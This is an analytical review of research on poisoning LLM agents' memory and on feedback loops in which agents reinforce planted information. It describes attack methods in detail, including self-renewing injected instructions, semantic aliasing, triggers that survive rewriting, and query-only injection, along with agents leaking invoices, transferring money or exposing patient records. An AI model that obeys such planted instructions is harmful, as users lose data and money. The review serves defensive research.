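# Feedback-loop attacks on LLM agents: how an agent's own outputs reinforce poisoned information

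## What makes a poisoned signal self-reinforcing

In a feedback-loop attack on an LLM agent, false information enters the agent's data once, and the agent's own later outputs then appear to support it further. A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. An agent is an LLM that repeatedly reads data, decides what to do, and acts through software tools such as an email account, a search engine or a payment system. Many agents also write records of their work and read them again later, which is one way a feedback loop can form. Most research on the problem dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it consists of preprints and simulations.

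### How an agent comes to read its own output

Agent designs vary, but most share a routine that *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) describes in four steps. The agent observes its surroundings through tools, reasons about what it has found, acts, and judges whether the task is finished. If not, it repeats the steps. An agent with a memory also records what it did. A decision cycle is one round of reading, deciding, acting and recording.

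The recording matters because a model by itself retains nothing between sessions and can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. Developers therefore add a memory store, a set of records outside the model that the agent writes in one cycle and reads in later ones. The store soon holds more than fits in the model's input, so software has to select a few entries, a step called retrieval. *SoK*, a survey by Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) of agents that search for information, describes the usual method, in which the software turns each past experience into a list of numbers and fetches the entries whose numbers are closest to those of the current task. This method selects entries for their similarity to the task, regardless of whether they are true, and few texts are as similar to an agent's next task as its own record of the last similar one.

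Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for poisoned agent memory, write the cycle as two formulas:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the user's request in session $t$, $M_{t-1}$ is the memory store after the previous session, $\rho$ is the retrieval method, $c_t$ is the retrieved text given to the model, and $\tau_t$ is the session transcript. $U$ merges the transcript into the store, and may extract facts, rewrite them or link them to older entries. The retrieved text $c_t$ influences what the agent does, and therefore the transcript $\tau_t$ and the updated store $M_t$. The next session then retrieves $c_{t+1}$ from $M_t$. Every agent with a writable memory has this loop, and it is usually useful.

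An attacker can influence the feedback loop from outside because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Anyone who can edit a web page, shared document or email that the agent will read can place instructions there. If the agent follows them, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that misrepresents a user's preference to make the agent forward outgoing invoices to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the instruction as a preference and leak every later invoice, even after the email has dropped out of its input.

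A poisoned signal is any false or manipulated information that an attacker places where the agent will read it. It can be a plain false claim rather than an instruction, and both can reach the agent by the same route. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) identify four channels through which content enters an agent's memory, and warn that a single hostile write can influence behaviour for a long time.

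### Three conditions

Long influence is not yet a feedback loop. For that, three things have to happen:

1. A false signal enters the data that the agent reads.
2. The signal changes what the agent outputs.
3. The changed output alters what the agent reads later, so that its inputs favour the same belief more strongly than before.

Poison that enters an agent's context often doesn't change its output. Yang and colleagues tested five open-source memory systems by placing one piece of poison in one tool result and then letting agents carry on with ordinary tasks. With ordinary attack texts, the poison resurfaced in a third to nine-tenths of later tasks, depending on the system. But the agent did what the attacker wanted in only about a quarter of the tasks where the poison resurfaced, and in only about a seventh for one of the systems. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, retrieved a refined version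 of the poison from the memory system Graphiti in 38% of later tasks but acted on it in only 0.28%, so its contaminated memory created almost no feedback loop, at least on these tasks.

In the last condition, "output" includes replies, memory notes and search queries, as well as orders, published documents and account entries if the agent will later read data that they have changed. Mishra and colleagues describe an agent that invents a claim, uses it as context for its next search, and gets back passages that happen to fit the claim. The agent's next input then contains more apparent support for the claim than its last one did, even though the agent has written nothing to long-term memory.

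### An invented example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A small manufacturer uses an agent to buy packaging every month from one of two equally punctual suppliers, A and B. A web page that the agent consults contains an attacker's false claim that B delivers late, and the agent has copied this claim into its memory store.

In the first cycle, the agent retrieves this note and orders from A. The goods arrive on time, and the agent records that avoiding an unreliable supplier was a sound decision. In the second cycle, it retrieves both the planted note and its own, orders from A again, and writes a third. At the start of the fourth cycle, it has four notes that seem to count against B, and at the end it adds a fifth.

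Suppose the agent begins with a 10% suspicion that B is unreliable (odds of 1 to 9), and that one honest, separate report of late delivery should triple those odds. One report raises them to 3 to 9, or 25%. If the agent treats each of its own notes as a separate report, the odds triple again every month.

| Cycle | Notes against B when the agent decides | Independent origins | Suspicion, if every note counts | Suspicion, if every origin counts once |
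|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 90% | 25% |

The last column never changes because all four notes come from one remark on one web page. Independent evidence about B would have to come from a source whose errors do not depend on the belief being checked, such as an actual delivery from B. The agent has no such deliveries to record because it stopped ordering from B at the outset. Its notes on A's deliveries are accurate but have no bearing on B.

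An LLM does not literally carry out this sum, and experiments would have to measure how far its choices move as copies pile up. The arithmetic illustrates reinforcement, in which the agent's own outputs add copies of the poisoned signal or apparent evidence for it. When B offers a discount in the fourth month, an agent with one doubtful note might well accept, while an agent with four might well refuse.

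### Three neighbouring problems

The most similar effect is persistence, in which the poisoned signal remains available in later cycles. The purchasing agent would show persistence alone if it reread the planted note every month and never wrote anything about its choice. It would go on avoiding B, perhaps for years, but its preference would be no stronger in the fourth month than in the first. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) contains a clean test of persistence. The attacker has the agent store a lasting preference for a risky email tool, and the agent then works through unrelated requests chosen so that they should not strengthen the preference. The attack succeeds if the agent still picks the risky tool afterwards with no second injection. This can happen without the agent adding any support of its own.

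Persistence alone can do all the damage an attacker wants, so distinguishing it from self-reinforcement does not rank the two by severity, but it does affect how to interpret a measurement. *Weighted Memory Tree* (2026), a study of a memory design, reports "infection persistence" and an "amplification factor" separately. In one comparison, a simplified version of the design had the same near-zero persistence as the full version but a higher attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. A low persistence score evidently does not show how much harm the poison does while it is present.

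Errors can also pass along a chain of agents. In an example from OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, one agent mistakes an anomaly in a financial transaction for legitimate business, and the agents after it validate the mistake and act on it. The damage may grow at each step, since more agents rely on the error. But if no output returns to the first agent, it bases its next decision on the same evidence as before. The chain becomes a loop when the last agent writes its output somewhere an earlier agent reads, such as a shared customer record.

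Other attacks keep an agent running. In what Xu and colleagues call "termination poisoning", text planted in outside content leads the agent to conclude that its task is still incomplete. They tried ten kinds of fixed text on agents built on eight different models, using 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web browsing and file handling. The agents took on average 2.33 times as many steps as normal. An automated version, which first probes the target for weaknesses and then tailors the text to them, averaged 3.57 times as many steps, with a peak of 25 times. The tool responses were simulated, so the figures describe changes in behaviour more than actual costs. The agent is clearly looping, but the attacker wants to waste computation and doesn't try to change the final answer, so no false belief about the world has to gain support. One could imagine a hybrid in which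 every extra check turns up more to check, but counting steps would not reveal it.

### The blocked-path test

Unlike all of these, a feedback loop has a path from the agent's outputs to its later inputs. An experiment could test for a loop by blocking that path, keeping everything else equal, and checking whether the effect shrinks.

For the purchasing agent, one would run two copies with the same model, planted note and sequence of orders. The first copy works normally. The second writes its decision records to a file that it never reads. In the fourth month, B offers both copies the same discount. If both refuse it equally often, the planted note was enough by itself, and this is a case of persistence. If the second copy accepts more often, the agent's own records contributed to the first copy's refusals.

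Two precautions make the comparison fair. An agent that keeps rereading its orders from A may stick with A out of sheer repetition, poison or no poison, so the experiment also needs both copies without the planted note. Writing $E$ for the share of runs in which the agent refuses the discount, the loop's contribution to the attack is

$$(E_{\text{poison, open}} - E_{\text{clean, open}}) - (E_{\text{poison, blocked}} - E_{\text{clean, blocked}})$$

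In a hypothetical example, the poison raises the refusal rate from 20% to 80% when the feedback path is open, and from 15% to 45% when it is blocked. The increase is 60 percentage points with the loop and 30 without it, so half of the effect depends on the loop.

The other precaution is to replace blocked records with neutral ones of similar length. Otherwise, blocking leaves the store emptier, and the planted note competes with fewer records in retrieval. When Yang and colleagues filled the memory system Letta in advance with around 50 sessions of harmless conversation, the share of later tasks in which it retrieved the poison fell from 56% to 8%.

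In the closest published measurement on poisoned memory, Yang and colleagues traced the poison but did not block it. They marked the poisoned entries right after the attack. For each later session that retrieved any poison, they checked whether it came from those original entries or from entries that the agent's memory had gained or altered since. Between 60% and 82% of these sessions drew only on original entries. After an optimiser refined the attack texts for each memory system, the range fell to between 37% and 63%, and new or altered entries played a part in the rest. The agents also obeyed the refined texts more often when they retrieved them; with Letta, the rate rose from 24% to 64%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the original entries and those derived from them together "may reinforce" the malicious aim more than the originals alone.

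That conjecture is reasonable, but the data cannot confirm it because the attack's wording changed along with the number of descendants. A more persuasive text would produce both results without a loop. In longer runs that mixed several kinds of task, the attack's effect also weakened with distance from the injection in four of the five systems, whereas a strong loop would make it grow. However, the benchmark makes it hard for a loop to form, because it keeps retrieved text out of each new memory record, which closes the most direct route for copying, and never repeats a task within a run. The purchasing agent, which repeats one decision every month, is much more vulnerable to one.

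*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) summarises simulations by Kaneko and colleagues that come nearer to the test, though they involved no attacker. In these simulations, assistants repeated or took for granted personal details about a user, and the simulated user's replies then strengthened the profile that the assistant had stored. The researchers blocked this path at the agent's output by suppressing such statements in its responses. The loop weakened, and much of the benefit to response quality remained. This is only one simulated case, reported second-hand, but it shows that the test can be carried out.

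An easier but narrower test is to delete the original poison after several cycles. If the effect survives, later entries can sustain it without the original, as with payloads that make the agent renew them in its own memory. This does not show that the belief ever grew stronger.

### Unsettled names

Standard threat lists cover this problem under several headings. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers. In one scenario from the Memory Poisoning category of its *Agentic AI* guide, an attacker reinforces a false pricing rule in a travel agent's memory until the agent books charter flights as free. This resembles a feedback loop, but the attacker supplies the repetitions, so blocking the agent's own outputs would not weaken the attack.

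The guide's category of Cascading Hallucination Attacks comes closer. OWASP notes that false information in a single agent can compound through "self-reinforcement mechanisms", including reflection, self-critique and memory recall. The category also covers misinformation that passes between agents, whether the model made it up or an attacker planted it. The guide lists attacks that trap an agent in endless self-analysis separately, under goal manipulation.

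A later OWASP list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, divides the risks differently. In its launch post, OWASP (2025) illustrated Memory and Context Poisoning with behaviour that changed long after the first contact, which is persistence. It illustrated Cascading Failures with false signals running through automated pipelines "with escalating impact". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* paraphrases Cascading Failures as errors in one agent that spread across connected workflows, which is a chain. An OWASP scoring system instead uses the names Agent Cascading Failures and Agent Memory and Context Manipulation.

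Researchers don't use terms any more consistently. Yang and colleagues use "propagation" when one agent's later sessions create new poisoned entries. Lin and colleagues use it mainly for spread between agents and shared stores, and they classify an attack that renews itself through memory updates as persistence. Mishra and colleagues have separate terms for errors that cascade, invented claims that later searches seem to confirm, and self-criticism that shares the faults it is meant to catch. They present these as concepts and don't measure them. An incident report on the purchasing agent could reasonably go under memory poisoning, cascading hallucination or both, but readers couldn't learn from either label whether the agent's own notes had made the problem worse.

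## Poison that the agent copies back into its own memory

In the most literal feedback loop, a stored instruction makes the agent do something that stores the instruction again. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, built an attack of this kind. (They are a different team from Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, who made the MemoryDojo benchmark.) The agents they attacked keep the same model throughout, and only their memory changes, by one rule:

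$$M_{j+1} = F(M_j, C_j)$$

This is MemoryDojo's update in different notation. $M_j$ is the memory at the start of session $j$, $C_j$ is the session, including the text of any web page the agent reads, and $F$ is the developer's update routine. The attacker can only publish web pages, and can't see or edit the memory or talk to the agent. If the agent reads one of those pages during an ordinary task, the page becomes part of $C_j$, and $F$ may carry it into $M_{j+1}$. How the poison can survive later sessions depends on $F$.

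### A window that drops old text

The simplest memory is a sliding window. The agent keeps its most recent text up to a fixed length $L$ and deletes the oldest:

$$M_{j+1} = \text{Truncate}(M_j \oplus C_j,\ L)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ denotes appending the new session to the old memory. An ordinary injected instruction eventually drops out of the window as new sessions arrive. Yang, He and colleagues kept theirs in the window by instructing the agent to revisit the attacker's web page before taking any action. Each visit adds a new copy of the page, including the instruction, before an older copy drops out.

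The agent gets the fresh copy from the attacker's page, which it visits because of what is stored in its memory. Taking the page down or blocking its address should therefore stop the loop, unless the agent has also followed the planted text's request to write the instruction into its notes.

The poison can persist even if the agent doesn't renew it in every session. Suppose the window holds the last $n$ sessions and the agent renews the poison in each session with independent probability $q$. After a renewal, the poison disappears only if the next $n$ sessions all fail to renew it, which has probability $(1-q)^n$. For $n = 5$ and $q = 0.5$, that is about 3%.

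In the experiment, agents running on two commercial models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, first did three rounds of tasks designed to lead them to the poisoned page. They then did 20 unrelated tasks, such as finding the latest price of a product. The researchers compared their attack with four standard injection texts that could not renew themselves, averaging the results over three runs. The standard texts disappeared once the window filled up, while the self-renewing text was present in every round.

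This comes close to the blocked-path test, since the comparison agents had the same memory but no way to renew the injected text. The match is imperfect because the texts also differed in wording. But wording alone cannot keep a text in a window that deletes the oldest text first, so the agent's own actions must have kept the poison there. This is reinforcement in the sense of added copies, but it is weaker evidence about belief. The agent kept carrying out the malicious command at a high rate, while the standard texts' success rate fell quickly once the window had filled. However, a rate that stays high doesn't show that the renewed copies made the agent more obedient than the first copy did.

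### A store searched by similarity

The other design keeps everything in a database and retrieves the entries most similar to the current task:

$$D_{j+1} = D_j \cup \{\text{Evolve}(C_j)\}$$

$D_j$ is the database, and $\text{Evolve}$ is the step that turns a session into an entry. The entry may be the raw transcript, a written reflection on the session, or a refined piece of experience. The database deletes nothing, so the poison can stay without being renewed, but the agent may never retrieve it again. For example, an instruction that the agent saved while shopping may be too unlike a request to book a flight for the agent to retrieve it. The attack therefore wraps the same instruction in various sentences on common topics, so that almost any task resembles at least one copy. The researchers call this "semantic aliasing".

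The test used a database of 3,000 entries, with 300 rounds of baited tasks followed by 20 unrelated ones. The database ended up with about 240 copies of the poison, compared with about 100 for the standard injection texts. When the agent retrieved 50 entries, about 23 were malicious. Random selection would have returned about four, so the poison was much more likely to be retrieved than other entries.

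The count doesn't establish that the poison copied itself, although Yang, He and colleagues describe it as a text that aggressively proliferates. The baited tasks took the agent to the attacker's page 300 times, which is enough to produce 240 copies without feedback. If each round stored at most one copy, their text got into memory in 80% of the rounds and the standard ones in 33%, but the difference may only mean that the agent saved their text more readily. The researchers don't separate the copies caused by the tasks from those caused by the stored poison sending the agent back to the page. Counting the copies added during the 20 unrelated tasks, when only the poison gave the agent a reason to visit the page, would have helped. The experiment demonstrates accumulation and effective retrieval, and reinforcement may have contributed.

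The attack's success depended heavily on what the agent saved about each session. With raw transcripts, the agent carried out the malicious command in about 77% of later tasks. The rate fell to about 12% with written reflections and to between 3% and 15% with refined experience. Rewriting often discarded the long planted instruction as noise. Yang, He and colleagues argue that this is no real defence, since the agent can still turn a malicious action into a standing rule. Their objection holds for an attacker who needs only one leak, because a 12% chance per task would give a 92% chance of at least one success in 20 tasks if the tasks were independent. But rewriting hinders a copying loop more than a single write, because every new copy has to survive it.

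The researchers also tried three defences that change only the wording of the agent's prompt, and the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time. One defence, Spotlight, puts marks around outside text and tells the model never to obey anything between them. In the researchers' prompt, the marks enclosed the web page the agent was currently reading but not the retrieved memory, so the rule did not cover poison that had already reached the memory.

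### The deduplication objection

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) argues that the *Zombie Agents* attack has little relevance to realistic systems. They say an agent with a searchable memory must store the same payload hundreds of times before the attack works, and that simple deduplication, which discards repeated entries, would prevent this. They make this argument in their review of earlier work and don't test it.

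The objection applies only to the database version. The window version took three rounds of exposure and needs only one current copy. Deduplication would do little to stop it, because once the old copy has dropped out of the window, the next one is no longer a duplicate.

It is unclear whether the attack needs hundreds of copies, even for the database. Yang, He and colleagues chose 300 rounds to simulate long-term pollution of the memory and report no shorter trial, so ten rounds might have been enough or might have had no effect. They assume a single exposure in their case studies of a medical assistant and a shopping agent, but these are qualitative and give no success rates. A deduplication filter that removes word-for-word repeats would miss the same instruction inside different sentences. A filter that compares meanings might catch it, but could also merge genuine records of similar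 tasks.

MemoryDojo offers some indirect evidence. One of its five memory systems, Mem0, can skip a new entry that duplicates an old one. When Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues attacked Mem0 with refined texts, 46% of the later sessions that retrieved any poison included poisoned entries that had appeared or changed after the attack. Skipping duplicates evidently didn't stop new poisoned entries from forming, perhaps because a record of obeying an instruction doesn't duplicate the instruction.

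A single copy can also do a lot of harm. Torres and colleagues show this with their attack, GhostWriter, which reaches the agent through an email or a calendar invitation. In one example, the message claims that a colleague's email address has changed. They ran 16 such scenarios on five memory designs and four models, after filling each agent's memory with a simulated working week. The agents stored the false information in about 98% of trials. The average activation rate, meaning how often the poisoned memory changed what the agent did when a user made a harmless request, was about 60%. Each trial used one payload and ended after one later request, so it could show that the poison persisted but was too short to show reinforcement. Deduplication would not stop GhostWriter. So if the objection is right, it reduces the importance of copying much more than the danger of poisoned memory.

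### What happens after a single exposure

MemoryDojo inserts its poison only once, so repeated visits to an attacker's page can't have caused any copies that appear later. This makes it a better test than the 300-round experiment of whether an agent spreads poison through its own work.

The benchmark never copies retrieved text into new records, so poisoned entries have to arise indirectly. In its banking tasks, for example, the attacker wants the agent to transfer $10 to a certain account. If the agent retrieves the planted instruction and makes the transfer, the transfer appears in its session record, and the memory system may save it. In a later session, the agent can retrieve both the instruction and a record of having followed it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make the instruction look like an established requirement or a precedent.

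Descendants are poisoned entries that were added to the memory or altered after the attack session. The table compares how often agents running on GPT-5.6-Luna retrieved descendants with how often the attack worked. The middle columns cover only later sessions in which the agent retrieved some poison, and the last two cover all later tasks.

| Memory system | Descendants retrieved, ordinary attack text | Descendants retrieved, refined text | Attacker's aim achieved, ordinary text | Attacker's aim achieved, refined text |
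|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 40% | 63% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 18% | 37% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 23% | 54% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 22% | 46% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 38% | 52% | 20% | 30% |

All five systems produced descendants, so agents do add poisoned entries to their own memory after a single exposure. This is reinforcement by copying, with no baited visits to obscure it. However, the descendants rarely took over from the original. In every case, at most 18% of sessions retrieved descendants without any original entry, and for Letta under the refined attack, less than 1% did.

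It is less clear whether the extra entries made the agents more obedient. With the refined texts, systems with more descendants also tended to have higher success rates, but the obedience could have produced the descendants, since an agent that obeys more often leaves more records of obeying. Graphiti also fits the pattern poorly, because descendants surfaced twice as often under the refined attack but the success rate hardly rose. The language model that labelled the entries also counted fragments that preserved only part of the planted instruction, so some descendants may have contained too little of it to influence the agent. Determining whether the descendants increased obedience would require applying the blocked-path test to them.

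### Ways into memory

A copying loop needs some route by which the agent writes to memory. Dash and colleagues distinguish four, according to what prompts the write and what decides its content:

- Text that the agent reads can tell it outright to remember something, and the agent saves what it was told.
- The developer's standing instructions can tell the agent to save whatever seems relevant, leaving the choice to the model.
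- When the conversation grows too long or ends, the agent may compact it into a summary and save that.
- After finishing a task, the agent may turn what it did into a reusable procedure, often called a skill.

The last three depend on the model's judgement, so an attacker can use them without explicitly telling the agent to save anything. To compare them, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, and ran it on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. They checked whether the planted instruction reached long-term memory, and then whether it affected the agent's answer to a related request in a new session.

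Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of attempts that reached memory, then the share of those successful writes that later influenced the agent.

| Route into memory | Attack | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | Command to remember something | 18%, then 44% | 43%, then 86% |
| Direct command | Command that waits for the user to agree to something | 68%, then 14% | 76%, then 93% |
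| Compaction | False claim repeated across the inputs | 45%, then 11% | 85%, then 70% |
| Standing policy | False fact that looks worth saving | 8%, then 6% | 65%, then 42% |
| Standing policy | Invented record of a past success | 32%, then 12% | 73%, then 35% |
| Skill creation | Task with a malicious step | not available | 58%, then 62% |

Multiplying the two figures gives the chance that an attempt succeeds from start to finish, which ranges from about 0.5% to 9% for OpenClaw and from about 26% to 71% for Hermes. Every route sometimes succeeds, but the agent's design matters more than the choice of route. Hermes has a more permissive policy on what to save and starts compacting its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also places its saved memory in the model's instructions at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search it.

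But these rates come from a single model, and for some kinds of task, including email and web browsing, Dash and colleagues gave the agent the hostile text as a labelled block instead of letting it fetch the text with a tool.

MPBench measures one write and one later session, so its results are about persistence. Two of the routes could still contribute to a feedback loop. One is compaction, during which the agent treats repetition as a sign of importance. In the benchmark the attacker supplies the repetitions, but an agent that keeps restating a false claim in its replies might supply them itself, although MPBench doesn't test this.

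The other candidate is skill creation. Dash and colleagues argue that Hermes can amplify a poisoned skill through its self-improvement routine, which revises skills after use. The routine counts every step that ran without an error as validated, so a malicious step that runs smoothly looks more reliable each time, and later steps may come to depend on it. This would be reinforcement in the full sense, because the agent's experience would appear to confirm the poison. The researchers base this argument on the system's design and didn't follow a skill through repeated revisions.

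### Poison that lies dormant

Some attacks forgo copying to be stealthier. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted records that influence an agent only when a later request contains a particular phrase, the trigger. They targeted memory systems that extract facts from conversations and rewrite them. This process had defeated several earlier attacks by discarding the trigger or storing it apart from the malicious content, so Wang and colleagues linked the trigger and the content in a single coherent statement. They also optimised the trigger to look like the name of a person, place or organisation, because models tend to keep names unchanged when they rewrite text.

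With a single poisoned record among 2,000 harmless ones, attacks on three such memory systems succeeded on 77% to 95% of requests that contained the trigger. This is evidence that the low rates for reflections and refined experience in *Zombie Agents* do not reflect a general protection. Rewriting weakened one verbose attack text, but a text designed to survive rewriting mostly did.

Wang and colleagues also tested how long the poison lasts. After planting it, they ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation and let the memory system do one type of upkeep. Between 10 and 40 rounds, the attack's success rate fell from 96% to 92% when the system merged old entries, from 96% to 95% when it updated entries, and from 95% to 90% when it deliberately forgot some.

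These rates show strong persistence but no sign of reinforcement. They were already too high to rise much, but the attack's design also makes a loop less likely. The attackers optimised the record to stay out of ordinary searches, and an agent can't act on, write about or copy a record it doesn't retrieve. By contrast, the self-renewing text in *Zombie Agents* can renew itself at every task because it is active at every task. That also gives a user or a monitoring program far more chances to notice something odd, such as repeated visits to the same unfamiliar page.

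Wang and colleagues then tried their attack on Hermes through its normal chat interface. They presented a malicious medical recommendation as the user's own preference, opened a new session and asked questions that contained the trigger. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with three of the seven models, 96% with GPT-4o, 71% with GPT-5.4 and only 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. The same Claude model had followed the poison 88% of the time in an earlier test, where a separate memory system decided what to store and Claude only answered questions. In Hermes, Claude also saved the memories, and the poison got into memory in just 20% of attempts.

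The comparison is imperfect because the two tests differed in other ways, but it suggests that a model may refuse to store a claim that it would have accepted from its own memory. This would matter a great deal for a copying loop, because the model must choose to save the claim again in every cycle, while a dormant record has to be saved only once. It also means that success rates measured on one model, including the 77% in *Zombie Agents*, are a poor guide to success rates on another.

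These were researchers' tests on working software. Dash and colleagues also cite reports of real incidents involving Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock to illustrate the risk, but they don't describe what the systems wrote to memory after the first poisoned entry. If an assistant stores a planted instruction and follows it weeks later, the instruction has persisted, but determining whether the assistant also saved its own copies would require a log of its later memory entries.

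## Wrong decisions stored as examples to follow

A feedback loop can also form without the agent copying the attacker's text. Many agents save each finished task together with what they did, and later retrieve the most similar tasks as worked examples. If poisoned information causes a wrong decision and the agent saves it as a success, it will retrieve that decision as an example for the next similar task. The new decision is then likely to be wrong too, and becomes another example. Even if someone deleted the planted claim about supplier B after the first month, the purchasing agent would still find a record of a successful order from supplier A whenever it had to buy packaging.

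An ordinary mistake can start the same loop without an attacker. Most of the evidence about how the loop runs comes from experiments on such mistakes. Experiments on attacks mainly show how an outsider can get the first bad examples into memory.

### Imitation of ordinary mistakes

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies three agents with no attacker present. EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions by writing code that searches electronic health records. AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds. The CIC-IoT agent identifies types of network attack from features of the traffic. In most experiments, the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, started with 100 to 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, retrieving one to four examples for each.

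The researchers measured how closely each task resembled the retrieved tasks, and how closely the agent's output resembled the retrieved outputs. The two similarities rose together, a pattern they call the experience-following property. They found it in all three agents, and also with the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The correlation alone doesn't prove imitation, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

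A second experiment gives better evidence. Xiong and colleagues compared AgentDriver with a variant that retrieved the same past tasks but saw the correct path for each instead of the one the agent had chosen. This is close to the blocked-path test, since the variant never reads its own output. When AgentDriver stored every task, it did worse than the variant early on, and the gap widened as the run continued. Errors causing further errors could explain the widening, but so could a growing share of the agent's own flawed paths in what it retrieved. The memory started with correct examples, so that share would have grown even if the paths had become no worse over time.

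The damage depended on what the agents stored. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed correctly under four rules.

| What the agent adds to memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that an LLM judges successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that pass a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

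All three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they learned nothing, although the CIC-IoT agent's accuracy barely changed. Selective addition, which saves only tasks that pass a quality check, helped all three if the check was reliable. When an LLM did the checking, AgentDriver still did worse than with a fixed memory.

Xiong and colleagues then added selective deletion. One rule removes records that the agent rarely retrieves. Another removes records that have led to poor results. If the agent has retrieved a record $f$ times, and $\Phi_m$ is the quality of its work on the $m$-th of those occasions, the rule deletes the record when

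$$f > n \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{f}\sum_{m=1}^{f}\Phi_m \le \beta$$

The threshold $n$ prevents the agent from discarding a record after one unlucky task, and $\beta$ is the lowest acceptable average. With the reliable check, this rule added between 1 and 4 percentage points to the agents' success rates. With the LLM judge, it lowered the CIC-IoT agent's accuracy from 61% to 53%, because the judge's mistakes also determined which records the agent discarded.

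The researchers report that combining selective addition and deletion gained an average of 10 percentage points over storing everything, but the gain depended heavily on the judge. With both deletion rules and the reliable check, the three agents gained about 30, 17 and 4 points. With the LLM judge, the first two gained 16 and 3 points and the third lost 6.

The reliable check compared each output with a known answer, which a deployed agent usually doesn't have. The purchasing agent would pass most checks it could run on itself, because its orders from A arrive on time.

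### Planting the first examples

To exploit imitation, an attacker must get bad examples into memory. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that asking the agent questions can be enough. Their attack, MINJA, assumes that all users share one memory store and that the agent decides whether to save each task based on feedback from the user who set it. The attacker is an ordinary user who can't edit the memory or alter anyone else's questions. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would first have to take over or impersonate an account.

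Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks harmless questions about A and appends a false explanation that connects A's records with B. The agent accepts the explanation, writes out its reasoning and saves the result. The attacker then asks similar questions, gradually shortening the explanation. The agent retrieves its own earlier answers as examples, and they supply the connection that the question leaves out. By the end, the memory contains normal questions about A followed by the agent's own wrong reasoning. When the victim asks about A, the agent retrieves these records, follows the same reasoning and returns B's data.

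The shortening stage relies on a feedback loop, since each saved answer makes the next wrong answer possible with less help from the attacker. Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on a web-shopping agent, a question-answering agent and EHRAgent, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of attempts to inject a record succeeded, and the attack produced the malicious reasoning in 76.8% of cases. Neither figure measures whether the loop continues without the attacker. It could, because if a victim overlooks the error and gives good feedback, the agent would save another wrong example.

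In *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025), the attacker puts invented records of past successes in a file that the agent will read, such as a software package's README. Each record includes an unsafe procedure, and the agent saves the records as experience. When a later task resembles one of them in meaning or wording, the agent retrieves that record and copies the procedure. The attack needs no trigger phrase and lasts until someone purges the memory. If the agent also saves its own run of the procedure, it gains a genuine record that seems to confirm the invented one.

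A third attack, Obsessive Experience Poisoning (OEP), uses no false records. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind MemPoison, targeted agents that reflect on past conversations and draw general rules from them. The attacker is again an ordinary user without access to the memory, but the attack works only if the agent shares its rules with later sessions. The attacker submits unusual problems that an odd method happens to solve correctly, although it would fail on most normal problems. Each case also describes a disaster that would supposedly follow from using any other method. The agent checks the solution, finds it correct, and forms a rule to use the method on all similar problems.

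The attack was meant to cause wrong answers in maths and medicine and wasted tool calls in a third set of tasks. The table compares agents that learned from normal experience with the same agents after the attack.

| Agent and model | Maths accuracy | Medical accuracy | Steps per tool task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, GPT-4o | 91% → 40% | 87% → 43% | 1.2 → 2.9 |
| LangChain agent, GPT-4o | 93% → 39% | 86% → 45% | 1.2 → 2.8 |
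| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 99% → 29% | 93% → 69% | 1.3 → 3.1 |

The invented disasters accounted for most of the effect. With GPT-4o, the full attack succeeded in 59% of maths tasks, 52% of medical tasks and 72% of tool tasks. When the attack used correct solutions without the disasters, it succeeded in only 15%, 10% and 18%. Wang, Lou and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's aversion to severe losses, which they say safety training has strengthened. The comparison doesn't test that explanation.

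The attack worked best when hostile cases filled the batch that the agent reflected on, and had only a slight effect when they made up a small part of it. Many honest users sharing the same memory could therefore weaken the attack. After 50 harmless queries, the attack on tool tasks still succeeded 72% of the time, the same rate as in the main test. The rule persisted, but there is no sign that the agent's later work strengthened it.

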